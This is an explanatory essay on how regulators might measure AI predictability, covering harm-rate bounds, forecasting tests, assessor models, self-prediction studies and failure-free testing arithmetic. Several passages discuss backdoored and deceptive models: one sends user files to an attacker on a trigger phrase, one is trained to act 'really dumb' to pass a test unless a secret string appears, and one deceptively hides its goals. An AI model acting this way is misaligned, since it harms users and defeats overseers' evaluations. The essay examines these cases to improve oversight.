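### A bounded rate of harm

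Someone who wants to limit the database deletions can measure how often they happen. A system is predictable in this sense if the confidence bound on its rate of harmful behaviour is below a stated limit, for a stated operating distribution, failure criterion and judge. This doesn't require knowing what the system will do next, or why.

The rate has to account for severity because most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as Pan and colleagues point out. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of runs then has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent. Few regulators would treat these two agents alike, and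 setting a separate limit for each level of severity would avoid the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues also keep this figure out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability (by which they mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent could offset that harm in its score by being very consistent.

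### Mechanistic understanding

Somebody has a mechanistic understanding of a system if they can explain its behavior from its internal workings well enough to predict what it would do in untested situations. Engineers have this understanding of mechanical locks, but only parts of it for large neural networks.

Forecasting a system's behaviour doesn't require information from inside its network. The model that predicted GPT-3's failures used only external facts, such as the size of the language model and the type of task. An explanation after the event isn't enough to make a system predictable because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes, a language model can produce a human-sounding account of its own behaviour by imitation.

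One possible measure tests how well engineers can predict the effect of altering a part of the network whose role they claim to understand. They write down the effect their explanation implies, then make the change. The score is the share of these predictions that come true. A high score would support the explanation only for the parts they altered, so an explanation that covers a tiny fraction of the network could still score 95 percent. A regulator would also need to know how much of the system's behaviour the explanation covers, and there is no accepted way to calculate that for a large model.

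### Five hard cases

A fair lottery machine that draws six balls from 49 has almost 14 million equally likely results, so each draw has an entropy of 23.7 bits. Although nobody can forecast the numbers, a forecast that a particular ticket will not win the jackpot is almost always correct. Engineers understand the machine completely, and its randomness is intended and harms nobody, but a law that banned machines with high dispersion would ban it.

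A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into output that looks random. The same seed always produces the same output, so the program's dispersion is zero. Suppose customs officers use one, with a secret seed, to choose which half of the incoming containers to open. An auditor who has the seed can reproduce every choice and gets a Brier score of 0. A smuggler without the seed can do no better than 0.25, the score for always saying 0.5. The officers want both results, so a rule requiring the program to be predictable would have to specify who should be able to predict it.

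A strong chess engine will beat an amateur almost every time, but the amateur can't predict its moves. If they could, they would play as well as the engine. Given the same position twice, the engine may or may not choose the same move, depending on how it divides the search among processors. Engineers understand the search, which people wrote by hand, much better than the learned network that many modern engines use to judge positions.

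The fourth case is a hospital pump that gives every patient double the prescribed dose because of a programming error. Its behavior has zero dispersion, and once the hospital knows about the error, anyone can forecast the result and a programmer can explain it. The pump passes every test of predictability except the limit on harm.

The last case is a model that behaves well unless its input contains a particular phrase, which makes it send the user's files to an attacker. It does the same thing each time it receives the same input. If the phrase appears in one ordinary query per million, a forecaster who has never heard of it will still have an almost perfect Brier score. A long test on ordinary queries will probably find nothing and support a low upper bound on the rate of harm. That bound no longer holds once someone who knows the phrase starts sending it.

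| Case | Dispersion | Forecastability | Rate of harm | Mechanistic understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery machine | Very high | None for the numbers, near perfect for whether a ticket wins | Near zero | Full |
| Pseudorandom generator | Zero with a fixed seed | Perfect with the seed, no better than chance without it | Near zero | Full |
| Chess engine | Zero to moderate | Poor for moves, near perfect for the result | Near zero | Partial |
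| Double-dosing pump | Zero | Perfect once someone knows of the error | Every use | Full |
| Model with a hidden trigger | Low | Near perfect in ordinary use, useless against an attacker | Very low in ordinary use, up to every query in an attack | Almost none until someone finds the trigger |

Only the limit on harm gives the right verdict in the first four cases. In every other column, the pump looks at least as good as the lottery machine. The limit on harm can fail badly in the fifth case. Repeated runs on ordinary queries won't reveal the trigger, though a search for inputs that cause harm might, and a sufficiently complete understanding of the network would.

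### Splitting errors into bias and variance

It matters to an inspector whether an agent makes the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts, Error = Bias² + Variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same error, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

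Suppose the rules require an agent to refuse a certain refund, and testers ask it 30 times. If the agent approves the refund every time, all the error is bias. If it approves the refund 15 times, the average answer is halfway between right and wrong, so squared bias and variance are both 0.25, and the incoherence is 0.5.

In most experiments, the team sampled each model at least 30 times per question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all much weaker than today's models. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI safety. The main analysis of the multiple-choice tests used a logarithmic version of the split, and a version based on the Brier score gave similar results.

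The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-average reasoning were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

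Model size had no such consistent effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed flat or rose slightly with size, and the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, but averaging is of little use once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending money.

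Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), partly because a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In the post's comments, Hägele and colleagues accept that this follows from their definition, and one of them suggests that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. They maintain that the result for task length is very robust.

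Another drawback for a regulator is that, for a question with two possible answers, the ratio equals one minus the error rate. An agent that wrongly approves the refund 27 times out of 30 has an incoherence of 0.1, and one that does so only three times has an incoherence of 0.9. A legal limit on incoherence would fail the better agent. Reporting bias and variance separately would be safer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length, which is that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. That would be a fact about the questions, not the models, and the comparison within questions doesn't rule it out. Which explanation is correct matters for theories of how AI will fail, but much less for an inspector, who needs more repeated runs on long tasks either way. If an agent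 fails on one run in ten, the chance of missing the failure is 90 percent with a single run and about 4 percent with 30 independent runs. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that different faults can produce the same scatter but need different repairs, so a developer can't tell from the variance alone what to fix.

### What a regulator should want

The case for regulating the rate of harm is that people object to unpredictable machines mainly because the machines might hurt someone. A limit on harm addresses that concern directly, allowing the lottery machine and the chess engine but banning the pump.

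The other properties matter for particular purposes. Low dispersion matters where people in the same position have a right to the same treatment. If an airline's agent refunds one customer and refuses another in identical circumstances, the airline may be legally liable even if the average refund rate is right. In a brainstorming tool, however, giving the same ideas every time would be a defect, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Forecastability matters where somebody can use the forecast, for instance to take over from the machine or keep it away from a task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful to someone who checks its work but is unacceptable working unsupervised.

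A system's rate of harm depends on the mix of cases it handles, and that mix will change. Rabanser and colleagues would rather have a system with predictable failures than one with rarer failures that nobody can predict. Suppose a refund agent makes a serious error on one in 1,000 ordinary bookings and one in 20 bookings in foreign currencies. It would make about two errors per 1,000 requests at an airline where 2 percent of requests involve foreign currency, and about 16 at an airline where 30 percent do. A regulator who certified the agent using only its average at the first airline would not know to expect the higher rate at the second. A regulator who knew where the errors occur could require the agent to pass foreign-currency bookings to a person. The agent would then make about one error per 1,000 of the requests it still handled at either airline.

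This is a good reason to demand failure rates for each important condition as well as an overall average. The limit on harm is still needed, because a limit on unpredictability alone would allow the car that reliably crashes in fog. The regulator can apply the limit on harm to the agent together with its rule for handing over difficult cases, which makes the limit easier to meet for a developer who can forecast failures.

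The reply is harder to answer for the model with a hidden trigger, because nobody can ask for the failure rate under an unknown condition. Mechanistic understanding would help most here, but it is the property with the least developed measure. For now, a regulator could ask a developer to search the network for triggers and report the results, but couldn't set a score that proves there are none.

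## Tests that ask someone to forecast the system's behaviour

There is no agreed measure of how well engineers understand a network, but people who understand a system should at least be able to predict its behaviour. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, based a test on that idea in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). To get a powerful language model approved, its developers would have to forecast its output in fine detail without running it.

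### Turner's proposal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and developers taking the test have to forecast those probabilities.

1. The government supplies hundreds of varied prompts, with a new set for every attempt at the test.
2. For each prompt, the developers write down the probabilities they expect for the next token. In Turner's example, the prompt is "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the forecast gives "unlocked" 4 percent and "achieved" 1.5 percent.
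3. The developers may not run the model. They may use other AI systems to help only if they can predict those systems to the same standard.
4. The examiner compares the forecasts with the model's real probabilities. The average error, measured on the logarithm of the probability, has to stay within a fixed tolerance.

Because the test uses logarithms, the error depends on the ratio between the forecast and the real probability. If the real probability of "unlocked" is 4 percent, a forecast of 2 percent is off by ln 2, or about 0.7, and a forecast of 0.4 percent is off by ln 10, or about 2.3. Turner didn't suggest a figure for the tolerance, but did suggest giving extra weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent.

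Turner expected this test to have several benefits. Developers probably couldn't forecast behaviour in this much detail without understanding the model well, so companies that wanted approval would have to pay for research into how their models work. More erratic models would be harder to get approved, which would discourage developers from building them. A company that claimed to have changed an approved model only slightly could prove it by predicting the new version's behaviour. The test also doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI might go wrong.

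### Objections and replies

The test may be impossible to pass. Turner shared this worry, and thought that serious effort would probably be needed to pass it even for a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters, about as many as the DriveZero driving policy has. One commenter called the proposal an outright ban on machine learning, arguing that nobody can predict whether a handwriting-recognition network will mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8. Turner answered that a regulator could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it, and that a long halt to new frontier models would be good. But a looser tolerance weakens the case that passing requires real understanding.

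Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, doubted that forecasting a model's behaviour requires understanding the model. Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), written before Turner's post, argued that skill at predicting a model's ordinary behaviour might not carry over to the dangerous cases, and that nobody can check this if the model misbehaves only in conditions testers can't create. In the discussion of Turner's proposal, Hubinger imagined a deceptive superintelligent model that continues web text perfectly because doing so serves some other goal. Its developers could forecast its output well by studying web text, but they would learn nothing about what it would do given a good opportunity to act against them.

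Turner replied that precise probabilities probably reveal something about a model's internal structure, but was unsure how much. Turner also suggested asking developers to forecast the output after someone alters the model's internal signals, which would be harder because knowing web text wouldn't be enough.

Another commenter noted that, read literally, the rule would let developers deploy a model that hurts people, as long as they could reliably predict that it would. Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability and that other tests would have to cover safety.

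Developers could also tune a model to the test. One suggestion was to train it to favour common word pairs, so that a simple table of which word tends to follow which would predict it just well enough to pass. Turner thought this would hurt the model's performance too much. A harder case to answer was a model trained to be "really dumb" unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The developers forecast the dumb version's behaviour, pass the test, and then use the string. The commenter who proposed this compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected a test. Turner was concerned about this case and didn't offer a fix. Like the earlier example, this model has a hidden trigger, but here the developer plants it on purpose, so an inspector would do better to look through the training records than to ask for more forecasts.

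Turner first presented the test as a sufficient condition for deploying powerful language models. On 26 June 2023 Turner withdrew that claim, writing that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and treat forecasting as one tool among several. Turner wrote in a March 2024 note that he no longer endorsed the proposal at all, "as I realized I don't believe in deceptive alignment". Deceptive alignment is the idea that a model might behave well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Rejecting that idea removes much of the motive for so strict a test, but it doesn't affect whether the test would work, because a developer with a secret string could still cheat whatever the model's goals.

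### A test with yes-or-no answers

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes an easier version of this test for a regulator that licenses high-risk models. The developer submits a model and its own test results. The regulator then writes similar tests with more varied inputs and describes them to the developer in a monitored setting where nobody can run the model. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test. A developer who does little better than chance might face more testing or closer monitoring, or be refused a licence.

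Chan puts chance accuracy at about 50 percent, which is right only if the model succeeds about half the time. Chan also suggests a standard that avoids this problem by requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

Underestimating a dangerous capability may be worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate everything. To prevent this, Chan proposes marking the developer's reasoning as well as the forecasts. That would probably help, though two examiners may well give the same reasoning different marks.

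Chan also asks why a developer shouldn't simply run more tests. If an inspector can stage a situation, running the system in it shows directly what it does. Forecasts are useful for situations nobody has staged, and for operators who want to screen tasks before giving them to the system. Both uses need forecasts that stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

### Assessor models

An assessor is a separate model that estimates a system's chance of success on a task before the system attempts it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors. Each assessor was trained on a record of which exam questions the language model had answered correctly, and its only input was the text of the question, converted into numbers.

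The assessors were scored partly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect assessor gets 1. Most pairs scored close to 0.5, and the best were near 0.7. Results were worse on a second set of questions, of a kind the assessors hadn't trained on.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions an operator could accept while keeping the language model's errors below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20 percent, an operator using the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions. The share dropped sharply at 10 percent and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5 percent.

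In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) got better results by describing questions in terms of what they demand. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each one requires, and on how hard the answer is to guess. They then trained an assessor to predict from these ratings whether each of 15 language models would succeed. They compared it with an assessor that used features of the text and with a language model fine-tuned to make the forecasts. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

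| Questions used for testing | Rated demands | Text features | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

A regulator who tested only on familiar tasks would see little difference between the three forecasting methods. On new benchmarks, the text-feature assessor did slightly worse than guessing. Forecasts based on rated demands differed from the real success rates on those benchmarks by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

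The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained too few questions hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so it has presumably become harder to find enough failures to train an assessor on.

Scores are higher in work on agents. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a small language model predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,372 samples from tasks it had not trained on, though those tasks could come from the same benchmarks as its training tasks. Predicting failures accurately doesn't mean that anyone can prevent them.

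*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such scores. It studied predictors of failure for agents that fix reported software problems. AUROC compares failures with successes, and in 99.66 percent of these comparisons the failure and the success came from different problems. A score based only on how hard each problem was reached an AUROC of 0.92. The predictors were mostly detecting hard problems and weak models. That is enough for deciding which tasks to keep away from an agent, but an operator can't use it to tell which of five attempts at the same task is about to go wrong.

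An assessor can also look inside the network. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple statistical models on a language model's internal activity just before it began to answer, and these could predict whether the answer would be right. The questions that were difficult for the model differed systematically from those that were difficult for people, so this method might catch failures that people would not expect. The regulator would need access to the network's internal activity, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

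### Models that predict themselves

The easiest forecaster to use is the model itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after each task, which is easier than forecasting the result beforehand. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely than older models' did. On a benchmark of general assistant tasks, however, newer agents were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

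Regulators will often care more about how a system behaves than whether it succeeds. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, three of them counted twice (with and without reasoning), to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on matters such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who wrongly objects to a correct answer. For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in various situations, then checked whether its predictions were higher for the situations where it misbehaved more. They scored this as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions were useless.

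| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

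An inspector would learn more about where a model would misbehave by measuring other models than by asking the model itself. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, on any subject. Models were also biased in their own favour. For harmful behaviour, they predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

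The behaviour of other models is also a poor predictor where models differ most. On one of two evaluations of agents that have to follow a policy, predictions from the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of −0.09, and no method did better than 0.24. Blandfort and Pawar note that the forecaster in that evaluation saw only the opening of a long interaction. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

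Researchers disagree about whether a model has special access to facts about itself. *Looking Inward* (2024), which started much of this work, found that models not trained to predict themselves mostly did worse than a forecaster who always names the most common answer. Models trained on their own behaviour predicted themselves better than other models trained to predict them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models predict similar models well and every model is most similar to itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models asked about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, did no better than chance.

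*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have special access to their own workings on some tasks, but not reliably, which is too weak a basis for a certificate.

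*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also partly tests Turner's hope that good forecasts would require understanding. The researchers gave an AI forecaster a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers then gave the forecaster three tools for reading the model's internal activity. None improved its forecasts, although the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately planted in models. So for now, the best forecasters may be people who read transcripts well rather than experts on the network, much as Hubinger feared.

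### People who predict models

People do badly at forecasting a system's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which players forecast whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly and did only slightly better than random guessing. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite research in which explanations written by a language model didn't help people judge whether its claims were right.

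*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) suggests why. It studied how seeing a model answer one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. People reason about the model much as they would about a person. One participant wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the study found that people overestimate how well models will perform, especially larger models when the stakes are high.

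The models in these studies are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so a person who always forecasts success will be right more often, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes any easier to foresee. This also affects Chan's control group, because if its members do little better than guessing, a developer could beat them without knowing much.

### A worked pass mark

A forecaster should be allowed to answer "I don't know", because an operator can send those tasks to a person. But a forecaster who declines every difficult case will have a very small error on the rest, so the pass mark has to include a penalty for declining.

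Suppose a regulator tests a forecaster on 1,000 tasks that an agent will attempt. Each forecast costs its Brier penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, and each refusal costs a flat 0.16. To pass, the average cost has to be 0.10 or less. With these numbers, an honest forecaster does best to decline when the chance of success is between 20 and 80 percent. Assume the forecaster can sort the tasks into three groups and knows the success rate in each:

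| Group | Tasks | Agent's success rate | Expected cost of a forecast | Best choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 0.0475 | Forecast | 28.5 |
| Middling | 300 | 60% | 0.24 | Decline | 48 |
| Hard | 100 | 10% | 0.09 | Forecast | 9 |

The total penalty is 85.5, or 0.086 per task, so the forecaster passes after declining 30 percent of the tasks. The forecaster would fail by forecasting every task, with a penalty of 0.11 per task, or by declining every task, with a penalty of 0.16. A forecaster who knows only the agent's overall success rate of 76 percent can't get below 0.16.

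Now suppose the regulator switches to an unfamiliar type of task, and the agent succeeds at only 75 percent of the tasks the forecaster considers easy. If nothing else changes, the average penalty rises to 0.19, and the forecaster would have done better by making no forecast. The regulator should therefore set the pass mark using types of task the forecaster hasn't seen, as the drop on new benchmarks also suggests.

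The rule also needs a limit on the agent's errors, because an agent that always fails is easy to forecast. Under the measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues use, an operator who can tolerate 5 percent errors could give this agent only the 600 easy tasks, and one who can tolerate 1 percent couldn't give it any. The 5 percent failure rate is also an estimate. If the agent fails on exactly 30 of the 600 easy tasks, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 7 percent.

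As with the rare database deletions, this kind of test helps little with one-in-a-million failures, because checking a forecast of their rate takes about as many runs as measuring the rate directly.

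## How much failure-free testing can show

When failures are rare, most tests find none, so a regulator needs to know how low a failure rate a clean record can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

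(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000.

Doctors know this as a rule for operations that have had no failures so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they see a reported complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3 percent.

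For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that a safety system that acts on demand needs about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of one in 1,000, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more trials, while making the limit on failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many.

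Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight public sets of test questions for language models. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. For the largest set, which has 2,100 questions, the bound is one in 701. Kaur uses these figures both to defend such tests and to criticise them. Supporting a limit of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and seven of the eight sets are big enough for that. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 trials, far more than any of the sets can provide.

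A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems, the problem that Truett found with single thresholds. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000, which is 28 times better than a limit of one in 1,000 demands. Allowing one failure in about 4,750 trials protects the public equally well against a system at the limit, and a system with a true failure rate of one in 8,900 would have a 90 percent chance of passing.

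### The 114-year test

Aviation has much stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

Two NASA researchers worked out in 1993 what it would take to test for this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a flight computer that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). If that chance has to be 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure:

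| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

Even 114 years is too short, because one failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. Suppose the tester wants at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, and about a 1 percent chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. The test then has to run until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same duration for a test with no failures, since a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

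### Fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend

Developers fix the fault behind each failure and go on testing, so the failure rate should fall. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix from it. If the curve were trustworthy, a developer could claim a much lower rate than tests of the final version alone would support.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an older experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time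 needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also depend on a trend seen in a handful of fixes continuing for another 11 orders of magnitude.

The waits are so long because testing finds the common faults first. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of those hardly changes the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 seconds, and testing had taken 70 times that long.

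A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood's cautious advice for safety-critical software is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free trials since the last fix. This advice seems even more apt for a learned policy, because developers often repair one by training it further, which changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a modern alternative that doesn't extrapolate a curve. It assumes that a developer can deal with any kind of failure once it has appeared, and puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will produce a new kind. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. If many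 species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find.

The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. In an experiment with about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, a language model sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance of encountering a new kind began at about 15 percent and was still nearly 10 percent after 3,000 sessions. The method also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put a bound on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited damage.

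### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three bounds the failure rate, but a passenger might prefer to know the chance that the system will run for the next 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this in 1993 for an observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate λ. They represented this ignorance by treating every possible rate as equally plausible.

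After t hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the observer's belief about λ has the density t e^(−λt). If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is one in 11. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the system had an even chance of completing another billion.

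The result depends on the assumption of ignorance, which Littlewood and Strigini call rather unrealistic. Before the test, their observer finds a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour just as plausible as a rate between zero and one. Somebody with good reason to expect a low rate could conclude more from the same test. Still, the assumption isn't unusually pessimistic, because after t hours without a failure it leaves a 5 percent chance that the rate is above 3/t, the same bound the rule of three gives.

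In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed how much testing each claim requires and left readers to decide whether that much testing was practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that others had misread the paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to all safety-related software, which ranges from a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system to the networks that run air traffic control. They also noted that computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests. The main doubt was now whether the simulator and the judge could be trusted.

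### Systems that run faster in testing than in use

Butler and Finelli had allowed for an exception of this kind. If each test input takes R hours to run, and the system receives K inputs an hour in real use, the expected test time for a failure probability P over t hours is about RKt/P. A system that rarely receives an input needs few test inputs to cover a long period of use. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour and 16 days at one a month.

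They didn't expect this to help much. Nobody can slow down the inputs to a flight computer, and systems with fewer inputs usually need longer to process each one. Someone also has to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

Xiong and colleagues trained a driving policy over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours. A failure-free test of the same length would support an upper bound of about 0.002 serious-injury crashes per million miles, some 75 times lower than the human benchmark in Los Angeles. But the bound would apply only to crashes in the simulator, and it would not cover any mistakes the car makes in interpreting its camera images.

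### Short queries and day-long tasks

A language model that answers short questions is much easier to test than a flight computer, because thousands of copies can run at once and each trial takes seconds. An agent that works on each task for a day is harder to test because each trial takes so long. The table assumes 1,000 copies of each system, three seconds per short query, and illustrative prices of a tenth of a cent per short query and $100 per day-long task.

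| Limit to support at 95% confidence | Clean trials | Short queries | Day-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 seconds, $3 | 3 days, $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 minutes, $300 | 300 days, $30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2.5 hours, $3,000 | 8 years, $300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 104 days, $3 million | 8,200 years, $300 billion |

Running more copies of the model at once would shorten the tests but not make them cheaper. The table also excludes the work of checking the answers. A person who spent one minute on each of three million answers would need about 25 working years, so in practice another model has to do most of the checking.

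OpenAI has run tests on nearly this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. After the release of GPT-5.4, they also searched about 700,000 responses from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, the bound for any particular kind would be about one in 230,000. They claimed a looser bound of about one in 35,000, because they assumed that their search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so, as they point out, it would probably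 not appear.

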